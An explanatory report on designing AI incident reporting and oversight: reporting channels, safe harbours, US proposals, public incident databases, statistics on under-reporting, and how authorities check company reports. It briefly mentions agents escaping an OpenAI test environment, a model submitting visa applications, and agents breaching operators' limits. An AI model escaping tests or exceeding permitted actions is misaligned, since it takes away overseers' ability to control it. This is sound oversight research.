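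An authority can avoid the conflict by running two channels. The second column of this table lists the paper's options, and the other two columns show one way to choose among them.

| Choice | Options | Compulsory channel | Confidential channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning; accountability | Accountability | Safety learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, outsiders, companies, employees, governments | Companies, to a regulator | Employees, caseworkers, researchers and tenants, to a body that can't fine anyone |
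| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security | All three, with different agencies handling each | All three |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss, harm | Harm and serious near misses | Anything, including hazards |
| Enforcement | Mandatory; voluntary | Mandatory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential, anonymous | Regulator knows who reported | Only the receiving staff know |
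| After the report | Sharing information, publishing it, audit, regulatory action | Audit and regulatory action | Sharing lessons without names |

(A *situation* is a hazard that something outside the system can now trigger. The outdated address file becomes a situation when a tenant moves house.)

Confidential reporting is better than anonymous reporting for most purposes, because staff can ask the person who filed the report follow-up questions. But according to the paper, fear of exposure deters some people even from anonymous systems.

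Who may report matters because few people report problems to a government agency. In a European Commission poll that the paper cites, consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency only 10% of the time. Most wronged tenants would likewise complain to the city, so the city should be required to pass complaints on.

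Companies' automatic monitors also miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Failures are harder to detect when their effects appear outside the company. For example, a software company's monitor can detect that the tool has crashed, but not that a tenant has been borrowing money for food.

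More channels also mean more confusion about where to report. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center addresses this by taking reports of everything from chemical spills to railway accidents and sending each one to the right agency. An AI authority could have a single website with one question at the start about whether the person has a legal duty to report.

### Aviation's confidential reports

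The usual model for a confidential channel is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the US aviation regulator, the FAA. A pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway can describe the mistake to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details from the report. With certain exceptions, the FAA can't use it to punish the pilot.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* attributes the system's success to these guarantees and to the FAA's decision to involve the industry in the design. ASRS has received more than two million reports since 1975, some with information that no other source provided.

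But the design doesn't work everywhere. US railways have a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined it by 2022. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective. NASA was a neutral recipient of reports in both industries, so neutrality alone can't explain why the aviation system succeeded.

The paper argues that AI companies are unlikely to cooperate as airlines do, because they compete fiercely and already withhold information about their models and training data. The FAA also runs some of its other reporting programmes with labour unions, which the AI industry almost entirely lacks. An AI regulator that became as close to the industry as the FAA is to airlines might start to serve the industry's interests.

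Removing names would also protect frontier developers less than it protects pilots. Thousands of pilots could have made the same mistake, but a description of an unreleased model escaping a test might fit only one company.

The city's caseworkers are a better match for pilots, because there are many of them, they do similar work to one another, and they see many mistakes before anyone is harmed. In one hospital study that the paper cites, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If caseworkers in 50 cities could report wrong flags in confidence, an authority might hear about the problem with the address file before any tenant missed a payment. A confidential reporting channel for AI may therefore work best for the people who use the systems, but most of the proposals focus on the companies that build them.

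### Compulsory reports of data breaches

Reporting duties can change behaviour as well as provide information. Some US states require companies to report data breaches to the state's attorney general. A 2023 study by Kesari, which *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites, found that these requirements reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. One possible reason is that companies took more care with data once they knew they would have to report breaches.

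The same study shows how much harm an exemption can do. Some states didn't require companies to report breaches of encrypted data, which a thief can't read without the encryption key. Companies then failed to report breaches in which the thief had stolen the key too. In states that closed this loophole, consumers' complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

Exemptions for AI tests could have the same effect. The reason for them is equally sound, but it does not apply if the test environment has a route to the internet, just as encryption does not protect data once the key is compromised. Legislators could limit the exemptions to tests whose effects stay inside the test environment.

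Vague terms cause similar trouble. When the US road safety regulator asked carmakers for documents about safety defects, some denied that there was a defect or that it affected safety. One of them later recalled cars for the problem the regulator had identified.

A reporting duty can also provide most of the data. Under mandatory rules, device manufacturers submit an estimated 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the US system for problems with drugs and medical devices. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose a system for AI based on such schemes in health and transport. A reporting duty is less effective for AI, however, because a company may never learn that its tool contributed to an eviction, whereas it can usually find out that somebody has copied its customer records.

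### From triage to a fix

*Triage* means deciding which reports need attention first. For the report of 1 August, an official would check whether tenants are still losing payments, whether other organisations use the same system and whether evidence could soon disappear. All three are true, so the report gets priority. The official can also use the register to warn the tool's other customers the same day, before anyone knows the cause.

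The agency that receives the report then refers the possible discrimination to an equality body and the outdated personal data to the data protection regulator. If each agency demands its own form, the company has to fill in several and no agency sees the whole case. In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate each other. One agency should therefore keep the full file and give the others access to it.

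Most reports need no further investigation, but a few serious ones do, and the company involved is a poor choice to lead those investigations. GovAI recommends requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and notes that the EU's rules don't require them. CSET has proposed an AI investigation agency like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes.

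The NTSB cannot regulate or fine. It lets outside experts and the companies involved take part in its investigations, and they have a reason to cooperate because they get access to what the investigators find. But a company that takes part can steer attention away from its own mistakes. AI investigators would need the company even more, because only the developer may be able to run the exact version of the model that failed. Investigators should therefore have a legal right to use that version themselves.

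*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes giving a government agency extensive access to query the model and some access to its internals. Ortega expects access to the internals to speed up an investigation but not to reliably explain why the model produced a particular output. Investigators would have to find the cause mostly by changing one thing at a time. For the city's tool, they could rerun the 38 claims with a current address file and see how many flags disappeared.

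Dixon and Frase also want investigators to examine how people relied on the system. If caseworkers approved each of the 36 stops within two minutes, a better address file would remove only one cause, and another bad data source could lead to the same harm.

After the investigation, someone has to make sure the fix is made and works. Hoefer describes the voluntary federal guidance of October 2026, which recommends a root-cause analysis, a report on lessons learned and stronger controls before the system resumes operation. GovAI goes further and recommends that regulators require developers to write a plan for fixing failures, and then check that the developers have carried it out.

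In the city's case, the authority could use the logs for such a check. Suppose the tool wrongly stopped payments to 38 of 600 tenants who had recently moved, or 6.3% (all numbers here are invented). Three months after the city starts updating its file weekly, the authority finds 5 wrong stops among 300 recent movers, or 1.7%. The fix has helped, but something else is still causing errors, so the authority should keep the case open. If it had only confirmed that the city now updates its file, it would have closed the case.

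The last step is to share the lessons across the industry. GovAI points out that the EU doesn't require developers to do this routinely. Ortega would let the agency order all relevant providers to make the same improvement. This is faster than waiting for each to have its own incident, but a measure that suits one company's model may not suit another's. In the nuclear industry, national systems collect reports and send only the widely applicable lessons to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

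The authority can safely publish the address file in full, because nobody can exploit it. But someone could exploit a method for getting an agent out of its test environment, so the authority should first tell the developers who can fix the weakness.

### Candour and liability

A frank report states what failed, when the company noticed and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor could use it to prove what the company knew and when. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Companies that fear lawsuits may also keep fewer records, leaving even a good investigator with little evidence.

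A simple model shows the size of the problem. A company that cares only about money will report an incident if

R < p × C

where R is what it pays after reporting, C is what it pays if the authority discovers the incident some other way, and p is the probability of that discovery. Suppose the fine is €10 million in both cases and p is 20%. Silence then costs an expected €2 million, so the company stays silent. To change its decision, the authority could cut the fine for companies that report to below €2 million, or raise the fine for concealment above €50 million. It could also do some of each. With €5 million after a report and €30 million after concealment, silence costs an expected €6 million and reporting becomes the cheaper choice.

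Those amounts are invented, and companies also care about their reputations and doing the right thing. But the formula shows why a safe harbour and a penalty for concealment work better together than either does alone. It also shows why outside researchers who find incidents are useful, because they raise p.

A *safe harbour* is a promise to limit or waive punishment for those who report under certain conditions. GovAI recommends piloting such arrangements, which makes sense because nobody yet knows how much protection AI companies need before they will speak openly.

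The US government's position on AI companies' liability has shifted within a few months. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent refused to have the government shield AI companies from liability, according to Pringle (2026), *If AI is going to destroy humanity*. In October, the administration embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, according to Eastland (2026), *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. Then in November, the White House task force reportedly advised federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months to encourage voluntary reports of critical incidents. This comes from *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on the news page of the software company Emergent, so the details may change.

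If the account is right, the protection applies only to regulators, so a hacked company or an injured person could presumably still sue. It also lasts only a year, and an investigation can take longer. A company that reports near the end of that year can't be sure how agencies will treat what they learn after it ends.

A longer-lasting safe harbour should protect the report but not the conduct it describes. Courts could not use the company's analysis of its own mistakes as evidence, but they could still use the logs, contracts and test results. That would let the evicted tenant's lawyer prove what the tool did. The company should lose the protection if it hides facts, reports late without a good reason or leaves a known fault in place. Otherwise, a developer could avoid punishment indefinitely by reporting each incident promptly, without fixing anything.

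### Who should run the system

Four proposals in the United States give the job to different bodies.

| Proposal | Who receives reports | Duty to report | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, 2024 | Agencies and other independent bodies that follow one federal standard | Mandatory for some incidents; voluntary and public reports for the rest | Independent agency investigates causes and recommends changes |
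| Federation of American Scientists (FAS), 2024 | NIST | Voluntary | Staff follow up credible threats and inform other agencies |
| Ortega, 2025 | One government agency | Mandatory, within 24 hours | Agency contains the incident, investigates it and orders improvements |
| White House task force, October 2026 | Federal officials | Task force has told developers to report | Process still in development |

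CSET combines three kinds of report to address a weakness it found in other industries. Voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare, while mandatory reporting limited to certain companies and events can't reveal anything outside those limits. A common standard would let a housing agency and a transport agency adapt the form to their fields and still combine the results. The plan is difficult because many agencies would have to agree on that standard.

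Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) make the FAS proposal in *Message Incoming*. They chose NIST because it sets standards and, like NASA in aviation, doesn't enforce rules. Their form would accept a lot of information but require very little. Contributors could hide their identity from everyone except the hub's staff, and would get earlier or fuller access to other people's reports. A company could refuse to share its own reports, but it would lose that access.

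Croxton and colleagues estimate that the hub would cost $10–25 million a year, compared with the $73.9 million in funding that the federal programme for mandatory cyber incident reports had in the 2024 fiscal year. The hub would cost less partly because it would have no power to compel anyone to report. A company with an embarrassing incident could choose not to take part, as most railways did. The hub's staff might also pass reports to the Justice Department, with steps to minimise retribution, so people who report would have a weaker promise of protection than pilots get.

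Ortega's plan is the strictest, but it covers only extreme threats to national security from frontier systems. Before releasing a system, a developer would write a *national security case*, a structured argument with evidence that the system doesn't pose unacceptable risks. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that argument. If a developer claimed that its model couldn't help a programmer without security training break into software, and such a programmer then did so with the model's help, the developer would have to report it even if nobody was harmed.

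This is a clever way to include near misses without listing them in advance. Its weakness is that developers write the claims, and a developer that makes vague claims has less to report because fewer events can contradict them. The agency could prevent this by setting a minimum list of claims. The plan also starts at public release, so it would have missed the agents that escaped from OpenAI's test in July 2026, although Ortega notes that developers could write such cases for internal use too.

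The White House process began with Anthropic's disclosure that a model had submitted visa applications. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the disclosure led to the task force's first "action". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) describes this as a more active stance by the administration. The task force then adopted a charter, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes a stern statement: "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

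Emil Michael, who is designing the process, was still discussing common reporting protocols with AI companies in November, according to Emergent. A process the companies help write may win their cooperation, as it did in aviation. But no federal statute sets out a duty to report, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that didn't, and a later administration could drop the process as quickly as this one created it.

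All four would also need practical guidance that doesn't exist yet. NIST held a workshop in May 2026 with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and elsewhere, and published the findings in November as Internal Report 8621. According to the report's list of future work, NIST's standard guide to handling cyber incidents needs an update for AI, model developers may need new resources to prepare for incidents, and organisations need better ways to share information about them.

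NIST's *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides from the workshop, separates attacks on AI systems from harm caused by misuse or malfunction. For attacks, NIST can adapt existing cybersecurity practice. It has less existing practice to draw on for misuse and malfunction, and plans to focus that guidance particularly on national security and public safety, which leaves wrongly stopped benefits a low priority.

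CSET's plan is the best basis for a permanent system. NIST should receive the reports confidentially, as Croxton and colleagues propose, and the gravest cases should be handled with the investigative powers Ortega proposes. Someone like the tenant could report a stopped payment under CSET's plan or to the FAS hub, which would cover illegal discrimination as well as security threats. Ortega's agency would have no reason to take the report, and the White House process, as described so far, is for AI companies.

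## What incident counts can and cannot show

The legal duties to report AI incidents are too new and too narrow for the reports to show whether AI is doing more harm than it did last year, so most published statistics on AI incidents come from public collections that depend heavily on the news.

### How the public collections are made

The AI Incident Database (AIID) covers harms and near harms from AI systems in use. Anyone can submit a story, and editors group stories about the same event into one entry. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named people. Most contributors send in articles they happen to come across, so the database partly reflects what those 123 people read.

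The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is mostly automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and passes on about 1,000 events connected with AI. Language models then classify each event as an incident, a hazard or unrelated.

The third collection is AIAAIC, which stands for "AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies" and also takes submissions from the public.

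| Collection | How entries get in | What counts | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | People submit stories and editors check them | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment, with an AI system implicated | Entry numbers up to 1,618 at the end of July 2026 |
| OECD AIM | Language models sort news events | Actual harm (incident) or plausible future harm (hazard) | About 19,500 entries in early December 2026 |
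| AIAAIC | Accepts submissions from the public | A sudden public event, such as a disruption or crisis, that causes or could cause harm | Entry numbers up to at least 1,695 by January 2025 |

The collections grow at very different speeds. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that AIID added 148 entries from May to July 2026, compared with 101 in the roundup for August to October 2025. OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) grew from about 18,935 entries on 12 November 2026 to about 19,533 on 2 December, or roughly 30 a day. At that rate, AIM adds about as many entries in five days as AIID added from May to July.

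Part of the difference is that AIM, the OECD monitor, includes hazards, which made up 37% of its entries when Mengesha and colleagues counted them. Its new hazards on 1 December included a forecast that AI could cause asset prices to collapse and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre in orbit.

AIM also counts some events more than once, because it groups articles about an event for four days and later articles are likely to become a separate entry. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for US cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

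*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) objects to an AIAAIC entry about industrial waste from a Microsoft data centre because no AI application caused the dumping. It also doubts that an entry about a copyright lawsuit over training data fits the OECD's definition of an incident. This second objection is weaker because the definition includes breaches of intellectual property law, although a lawsuit only alleges a breach.

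### What the news leaves out

Before an incident reaches a database, somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record and tell someone else. The database's editors then have to find the case and decide that it fits their definition. If half of the remaining cases passed each of these six steps (an invented figure), only one in 64 would reach the database.

A fatal robotaxi crash is likely to be recorded as an AI incident, but a late housing payment usually isn't, because few tenants know that software was involved. Mengesha and colleagues expect incident collections based on news reports to miss slow, scattered harms and harms to people whom English-language media rarely cover. Their example is a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes until its owner replaces it, without anyone ever identifying the pattern.

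Editors can fill some gaps by looking for missing cases, but this changes the count too. AIID added 109 entries from February to April 2026, according to Atherton's roundup. Many came from a deliberate search of news from the Balkans and south-eastern Europe, and some described deepfake advertisements from 2023 and 2024. A chart of entries by the date AIID added them would show a rise in 2026 partly because of this search.

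### Why a rising count need not mean rising danger

The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = exposure × harm rate × share of cases reported

An incident count can rise because people use AI more, because each use has become more dangerous, or because people report more of the harm. The consultancy RockCyber cites the 2026 AI Index's figures of 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a 55% increase. Without knowing how much AI use and reporting changed, we can't tell whether each use became more dangerous. TIME reports that AIID entries on malicious use have grown eightfold since 2022, while those on misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025. The fall in discrimination entries may mean that discrimination became rarer, or that journalists shifted their attention to chatbots.

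The city's tool shows how a count can mislead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the authority collects reports of wrongly stopped payments that leave a tenant behind with the rent. In the first year it receives 12 reports from 40,000 claims. The tool then spreads to neighbouring towns, and in the second year there are 18 reports from 90,000 claims, so the reported rate falls from 3 to 2 per 10,000 claims. An audit later finds that the share of cases reported fell from 60% to 20%, perhaps because the new towns never told tenants how to complain. The actual rate therefore rose from 5 to 10 per 10,000 claims.

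| | First year | Second year | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 12 | 18 | 50% worse |
| Claims | 40,000 | 90,000 | |
| Reported rate per 10,000 claims | 3 | 2 | A third better |
| Share of cases reported | 60% | 20% | |
| Actual cases | 20 | 90 | |
| Actual rate per 10,000 claims | 5 | 10 | Twice as bad |

Dividing by exposure reverses the conclusion, and correcting for missing reports reverses it again. The authority can also work out how much under-reporting would change the conclusion. The actual rate stayed at 5 per 10,000 only if 40% of cases were reported in the second year, and if the share was lower, the tool got worse.

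Dividing incident counts by the amount of AI news does not solve this problem. According to AIM's front page, incidents and hazards have fallen as a share of all AI news, but that share would also fall if newspapers wrote more about AI companies' profits. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and rightly describes its results as patterns of media coverage.

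### Estimating unreported cases from two lists

An authority with two lists of cases can estimate how many are on neither. Epidemiologists call this *capture-recapture*, after a method for counting wild animals. Suppose the authority has 30 complaints from tenants and 20 reports from the provider, with 6 cases on both lists (invented numbers). Tenants complained in 6 of the 20 cases the provider reported, or 30%. If they complained in 30% of all cases, the 30 complaints imply a total of 100:

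total = 30 × 20 ÷ 6 = 100

The authority knows of 44 different cases, so by this estimate another 56 went unreported. The estimate is rough, since 4 matches instead of 6 would give a total of 150, and 8 would give 75. Both lists also need to use the same claim numbers, because every match an official misses raises the estimate.

Estimating the total number of cases from the overlap between two lists assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more or less likely to be on the other. This assumption is often wrong because serious cases are more likely to get onto both. Suppose there are 200 cases, 20 of them severe. Tenants complain about 60% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones, while the provider reports 40% of the severe cases and about 7% of the mild ones. On average, this produces 30 complaints, 20 provider reports and 6 matches, so the authority would estimate 100 cases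 (30 × 20 ÷ 6), half the true number.

One list can also be a source for the other. If the provider learned of every case from a complaint, all 20 of its reports would match, and the formula would give a total of 30, as if tenants had complained about every case. A rule that makes the city pass complaints to the provider would therefore push the estimate too low, though the rule is good for other reasons. If the provider instead mostly reports cases in which nobody complained, there would be few matches and the estimate would be too high.

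AIID and AIM are poorly suited to this method because they probably draw on many of the same news stories. A large overlap between them might mean only that both leave out the same unreported harms.

The best second list is a random sample drawn by the authority. If it examined a random fifth of all stopped payments and found 20 that had been stopped wrongly, it could estimate a total of 100 without relying on anyone's willingness to report.

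### Separating harm from exposure

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for judging trends from public data. The analyst first writes a precise question specifying who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period, then estimates total harm and total exposure for two periods. Direct measurement is the best evidence, followed by a combination of partial sources, then expert judgement. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate.

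The two trends determine the category:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per use rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per use falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

Each estimate also gets an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means the true value probably lies between half and twice the estimate. A Monte Carlo simulation then gives each category a weight. If the direction of either trend is unclear, more weight goes to "unclassifiable".

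Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on five questions and could classify two of them. The figures cover 2024 and 2025, except that the cyberattack years start in November.

| Question | Harm | Exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chatbot conversations about self-harm | 2.4 million → 4 million bad responses | 4 million → 12 million conversations | Mitigating (59%) |
| Self-driving cars on US roads | 537 → 1,021 crashes | 57 million → 187 million miles | Mitigating (91%) |
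| AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms | 117 → 50 known breaches, but 927 → 1,300 across the sector | No usable estimate | Unclassifiable |
| Wrongful arrests after facial recognition | A few documented cases a year | Estimated 27% → 32% of US jurisdictions use it | Unclassifiable |
| Deepfake investment scams | 48,000 → 73,000 complaints about all investment fraud | Probably rising | Unclassifiable |

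The evidence that the crash rate for self-driving cars fell is fairly solid. Manufacturers and operators must report certain crashes to the federal road safety regulator, and the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles. The 2025 mileage of 187 million is extrapolated, largely from figures from the operator Waymo, but the rate would still have fallen unless the true mileage was below about 108 million.

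The chatbot result is much weaker. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied this share to all chatbots in both years. To estimate harm, they multiplied the number of conversations by the share of undesired answers, which they derived from OpenAI's own evaluations on difficult conversations. The fall in harm per conversation, from 60% to about 33%, may be real, but it is based on OpenAI's evaluations of its own models, extended to its competitors, rather than on incident data.

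The word "mitigating" could also mislead a minister who sees only the label, because the estimated number of bad responses rose by 1.6 million. Mengesha and colleagues advise reading each label with the estimates behind it.

The three unclassifiable results still show which data are missing. Nobody keeps a full count of facial recognition searches by state and local police, who carry out most such searches. Scammers don't report their failed attempts, and surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation.

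### Checking a news database against mandatory reports

Companies that test self-driving cars in California must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. These records make it possible to test a count based on news reports. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the California records with AIID's in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*.

Abraham and colleagues borrow the idea of phases from epidemic control. In their scheme, a type of harm can be unobserved, rare, rapidly expanding, persistent without effective controls, persistent but controlled, or rare because controls work. Their method corrects incident counts for reporting delays, divides them by exposure where exposure data exist, and adjusts for media attention. It then assigns each month to a phase based on the level of risk and its recent trend.

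One study collected 75 incidents involving self-driving cars from the AI Incident Database (AIID), dated July 2014 to February 2025, and compared the later years with California's collision reports. AIID had between 0 and 4 incidents a month, while California had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly figures was 0.12, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Allowing for delays of up to six months did not produce a statistically significant correlation.

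A month falls in the same phase in both sources 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa is 0.06, which means almost no agreement beyond chance. An algorithm that detects sudden shifts found three in the AIID data and five in California's, and only two coincided.

These results probably make AIID look somewhat worse than it is. AIID recorded no incidents in 54% of the months, a phase that never occurred in the California data, so the sources could have agreed on at most 46% of months. The AIID data also included crashes outside California and Teslas with a human supervising. The paper also miscounts the months between January 2019 and February 2025 as 85, when there are 74. Still, a regulator with only the AIID figures would have missed most of the changes in California.

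AIID's raw incident counts were flat from late 2020 to late 2024, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. The fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so it is weak evidence that the cars became safer.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should decide the phase, with statistics as one input. To illustrate this, they read the AIID reports and picked out three turning points: Waymo's first incident in 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. These choices are sensible, but the paper had already analysed the California data, so the exercise was not a blind test. A fairer test would give the news reports to experts who hadn't seen the official records.

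Their other case study covers 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. No official record exists for comparison, so they measured exposure by how many users had bookmarked eight deepfake tools on the software site GitHub, and media attention by Google searches. Raw counts rose sharply in 2023, but the adjusted risk had already risen in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months.

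The shift still appeared after changes to many of the model's settings. But bookmarks measure interest among programmers, who may never make a deepfake, and changing the settings doesn't test whether bookmarks are a good measure of use. The phase label was also partly a choice. The six-phase rules classified the recent period as "mitigated", but Abraham and colleagues changed this to "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any intervention reduced the risk at a structural level.

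Sean McGregor, who developed AIID, is an author of both papers. That makes their findings about the database's limits more credible.

### Whether coders classify incidents alike

A trend in one type of harm also depends on whether people put the same incident in the same category. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes variation between annotators as a challenge even with a harm taxonomy that CSET designed partly to reduce it. The measurements so far are small:

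| Study | Test | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) | 150 of 1,331 incidents involving children | Acceptable on the type of harm, moderate on how the system failed |
| *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) | Three coders, five AI security incidents | 71% overlap in tags on average; most disagreement was about harm |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Three or four people judging whether an entry matched a question | Kappa of 0.56 for self-driving cars, 0.68 for chatbots |

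The studies disagree about whether harm is the easy part of an incident to classify. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, two of the three coders had much less background in harm classification than the third, so training may explain the difference. The paper's 71% agreement rate is also not comparable with kappa, because it doesn't correct for agreement by chance.

Language models could classify thousands of entries cheaply. In the 2024 study, ChatGPT's tags overlapped with the human coders' by only about 55%. In the newer test by Mengesha and colleagues, a model agreed with people slightly more than they agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.69 and 0.81, but there were too few raters to show that the model was as good as people. Because MIT's tracker relies on models to classify AIID's entries, a pilot described in *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compares eight models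 with two expert reviewers.

Small error rates can badly distort the count for a rare category. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 incidents involve discrimination, and that a coder correctly labels 90% of them but also gives the label to 5% of the other 950. The coder would count about 92 discrimination incidents, nearly twice the true number, and about half of those labels would be wrong. If a different coder or model labeled the next year's incidents, a change in labeling could look like a change in discrimination.

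In November 2024, AIM switched its method from older machine-learning techniques to language models. The OECD has been relabelling the older entries, which is necessary before comparing the two periods. AIID has several classification schemes, but Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody had applied any of them to the whole database.

### The exposure data governments would have to collect

Few governments can calculate an incident rate for any use of AI except self-driving cars. For most other uses, companies or public bodies have the figures needed, or could record them, but no one requires them to report those figures in a standard form.

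| Use of AI | Events to count | Exposure figure needed | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits tools | Wrongly stopped payments | Claims processed and claims flagged, by software version | Cities and providers |
| Self-driving cars | Crashes | Miles driven autonomously, by place | Operators |
| Chatbots | Harmful answers about self-harm | Conversations on the subject, by country and age group | Chatbot companies |
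| Police facial recognition | Wrongful arrests | Searches, and arrests that followed from them | Police forces |
| AI agents | Breaches of the operator's limits | Tasks run, including tests and internal use | Developers and deployers |
| Deepfake scams | People who lose money | People who receive the offers | Population surveys |

The authority has to define the units, because a company could otherwise improve its rate by changing how it counts. A mile is the same length for every car, but an agent's "task" could be one web search or a week of programming. A company that split each job into ten tasks would cut its incidents per task by 90% without preventing any. Hours of operation, or the number of actions an agent takes, would be harder to manipulate.

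Totals also need a breakdown by the groups most at risk. Suppose the city's tool wrongly stops payments to 1% of claimants who have recently moved and to almost no one else. If the tool spread from the city, where 10% of claimants had recently moved, to towns where only 2% had, the overall error rate would fall even though recent movers faced the same risk as before.

None of this requires names or the contents of conversations. Every three months, the city could send the authority four numbers: how many claims were processed, how many were flagged, how many payments were stopped, and how many of those payments turned out to be valid. The authority could check the last number by examining a random sample of the logs.

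## Checking what companies report and acting on it

The software company's 2028 incident report, an invented example, listed 38 wrongly stopped payments. The company may have missed some cases or left out others it considered doubtful. An authority can check the number in seven ways.

| Method | What it can catch | What it misses | Legal power it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for documents | Internal test results that contradict the report | Anything nobody wrote down or the authority didn't ask for | To demand documents, and to fine companies for false or missing answers |
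| The authority's own tests | A tool that flags recent movers more often than other tenants | Faults in the city's data, such as an old address file | Access to the tool or model |
| Outside audit | Weak procedures across the whole company | Whatever falls outside the auditor's instructions | To order an audit and approve the auditor |
| Inspection | Caseworkers who approve flags without reading them | Bad habits that staff drop while an inspector watches | To enter offices and copy records |
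| Complaints | Harm that the company and the city overlooked | People who don't know that software was involved | To make the company and the city respond |
| Whistleblowers | A deliberate decision to leave cases out | Mistakes that no insider has noticed | To protect them from retaliation |
| Comparison with deployers and victims | Cases in the city's records or tenants' complaints but not in the report | Cases that nobody recorded | To obtain the city's records and match them by claim number |

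The comparison is the best place to start because it takes little effort and narrows the search. If the city's records show 45 wrong stops, officials can ask the company about seven particular claims instead of demanding every document it has. They should also ask for records the company made for other reasons, such as support tickets and engineers' messages, because these were written before any regulator asked and a company can word a new answer carefully.

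The authority's own tests can show whether a fault lies in the tool or in the city's data. Suppose it submits 500 pairs of made-up claims, and the two claims in each pair are identical except that one tenant has just moved. If the tool flags 60 of the movers and 20 of the others, the company can't blame the city's address file, because the authority supplied all the data.

Inspectors can learn a lot from a random sample of files. Suppose the city also stopped 1,500 payments that the company calls justified. If a share *p* of those stops were actually wrong, the chance that a sample of *n* files contains at least one of them is

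1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 2% and *n* at 150, the chance of finding at least one error is 95%. An inspector who finds no errors in 150 files can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 2% of the stops were wrong. But 2% of 1,500 is 30 tenants, so a clean inspection could miss almost as many people as the company reported. The inspector must also choose the files, since a company could offer only the ones it has already checked.

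Auditors can spend months inside a company, which few authorities have the staff to do. But the company usually pays them and decides what they may see. A law can reduce this problem by letting the authority approve the auditor and receive the full report. Even then, a manager who tells staff to leave out awkward cases probably won't do it in writing, so the authority may learn of it only from someone who heard the instruction.

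### What the EU AI Office can demand

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to request documents, get access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said the office could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

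A recall would affect many organisations besides the developer. If the Commission withdrew the model behind the benefits tool, the city's caseworkers would have to pick claims by hand the next morning. A recall also wouldn't work well on a model that people have already downloaded, so the threat is most credible for models that run only on the developer's servers.

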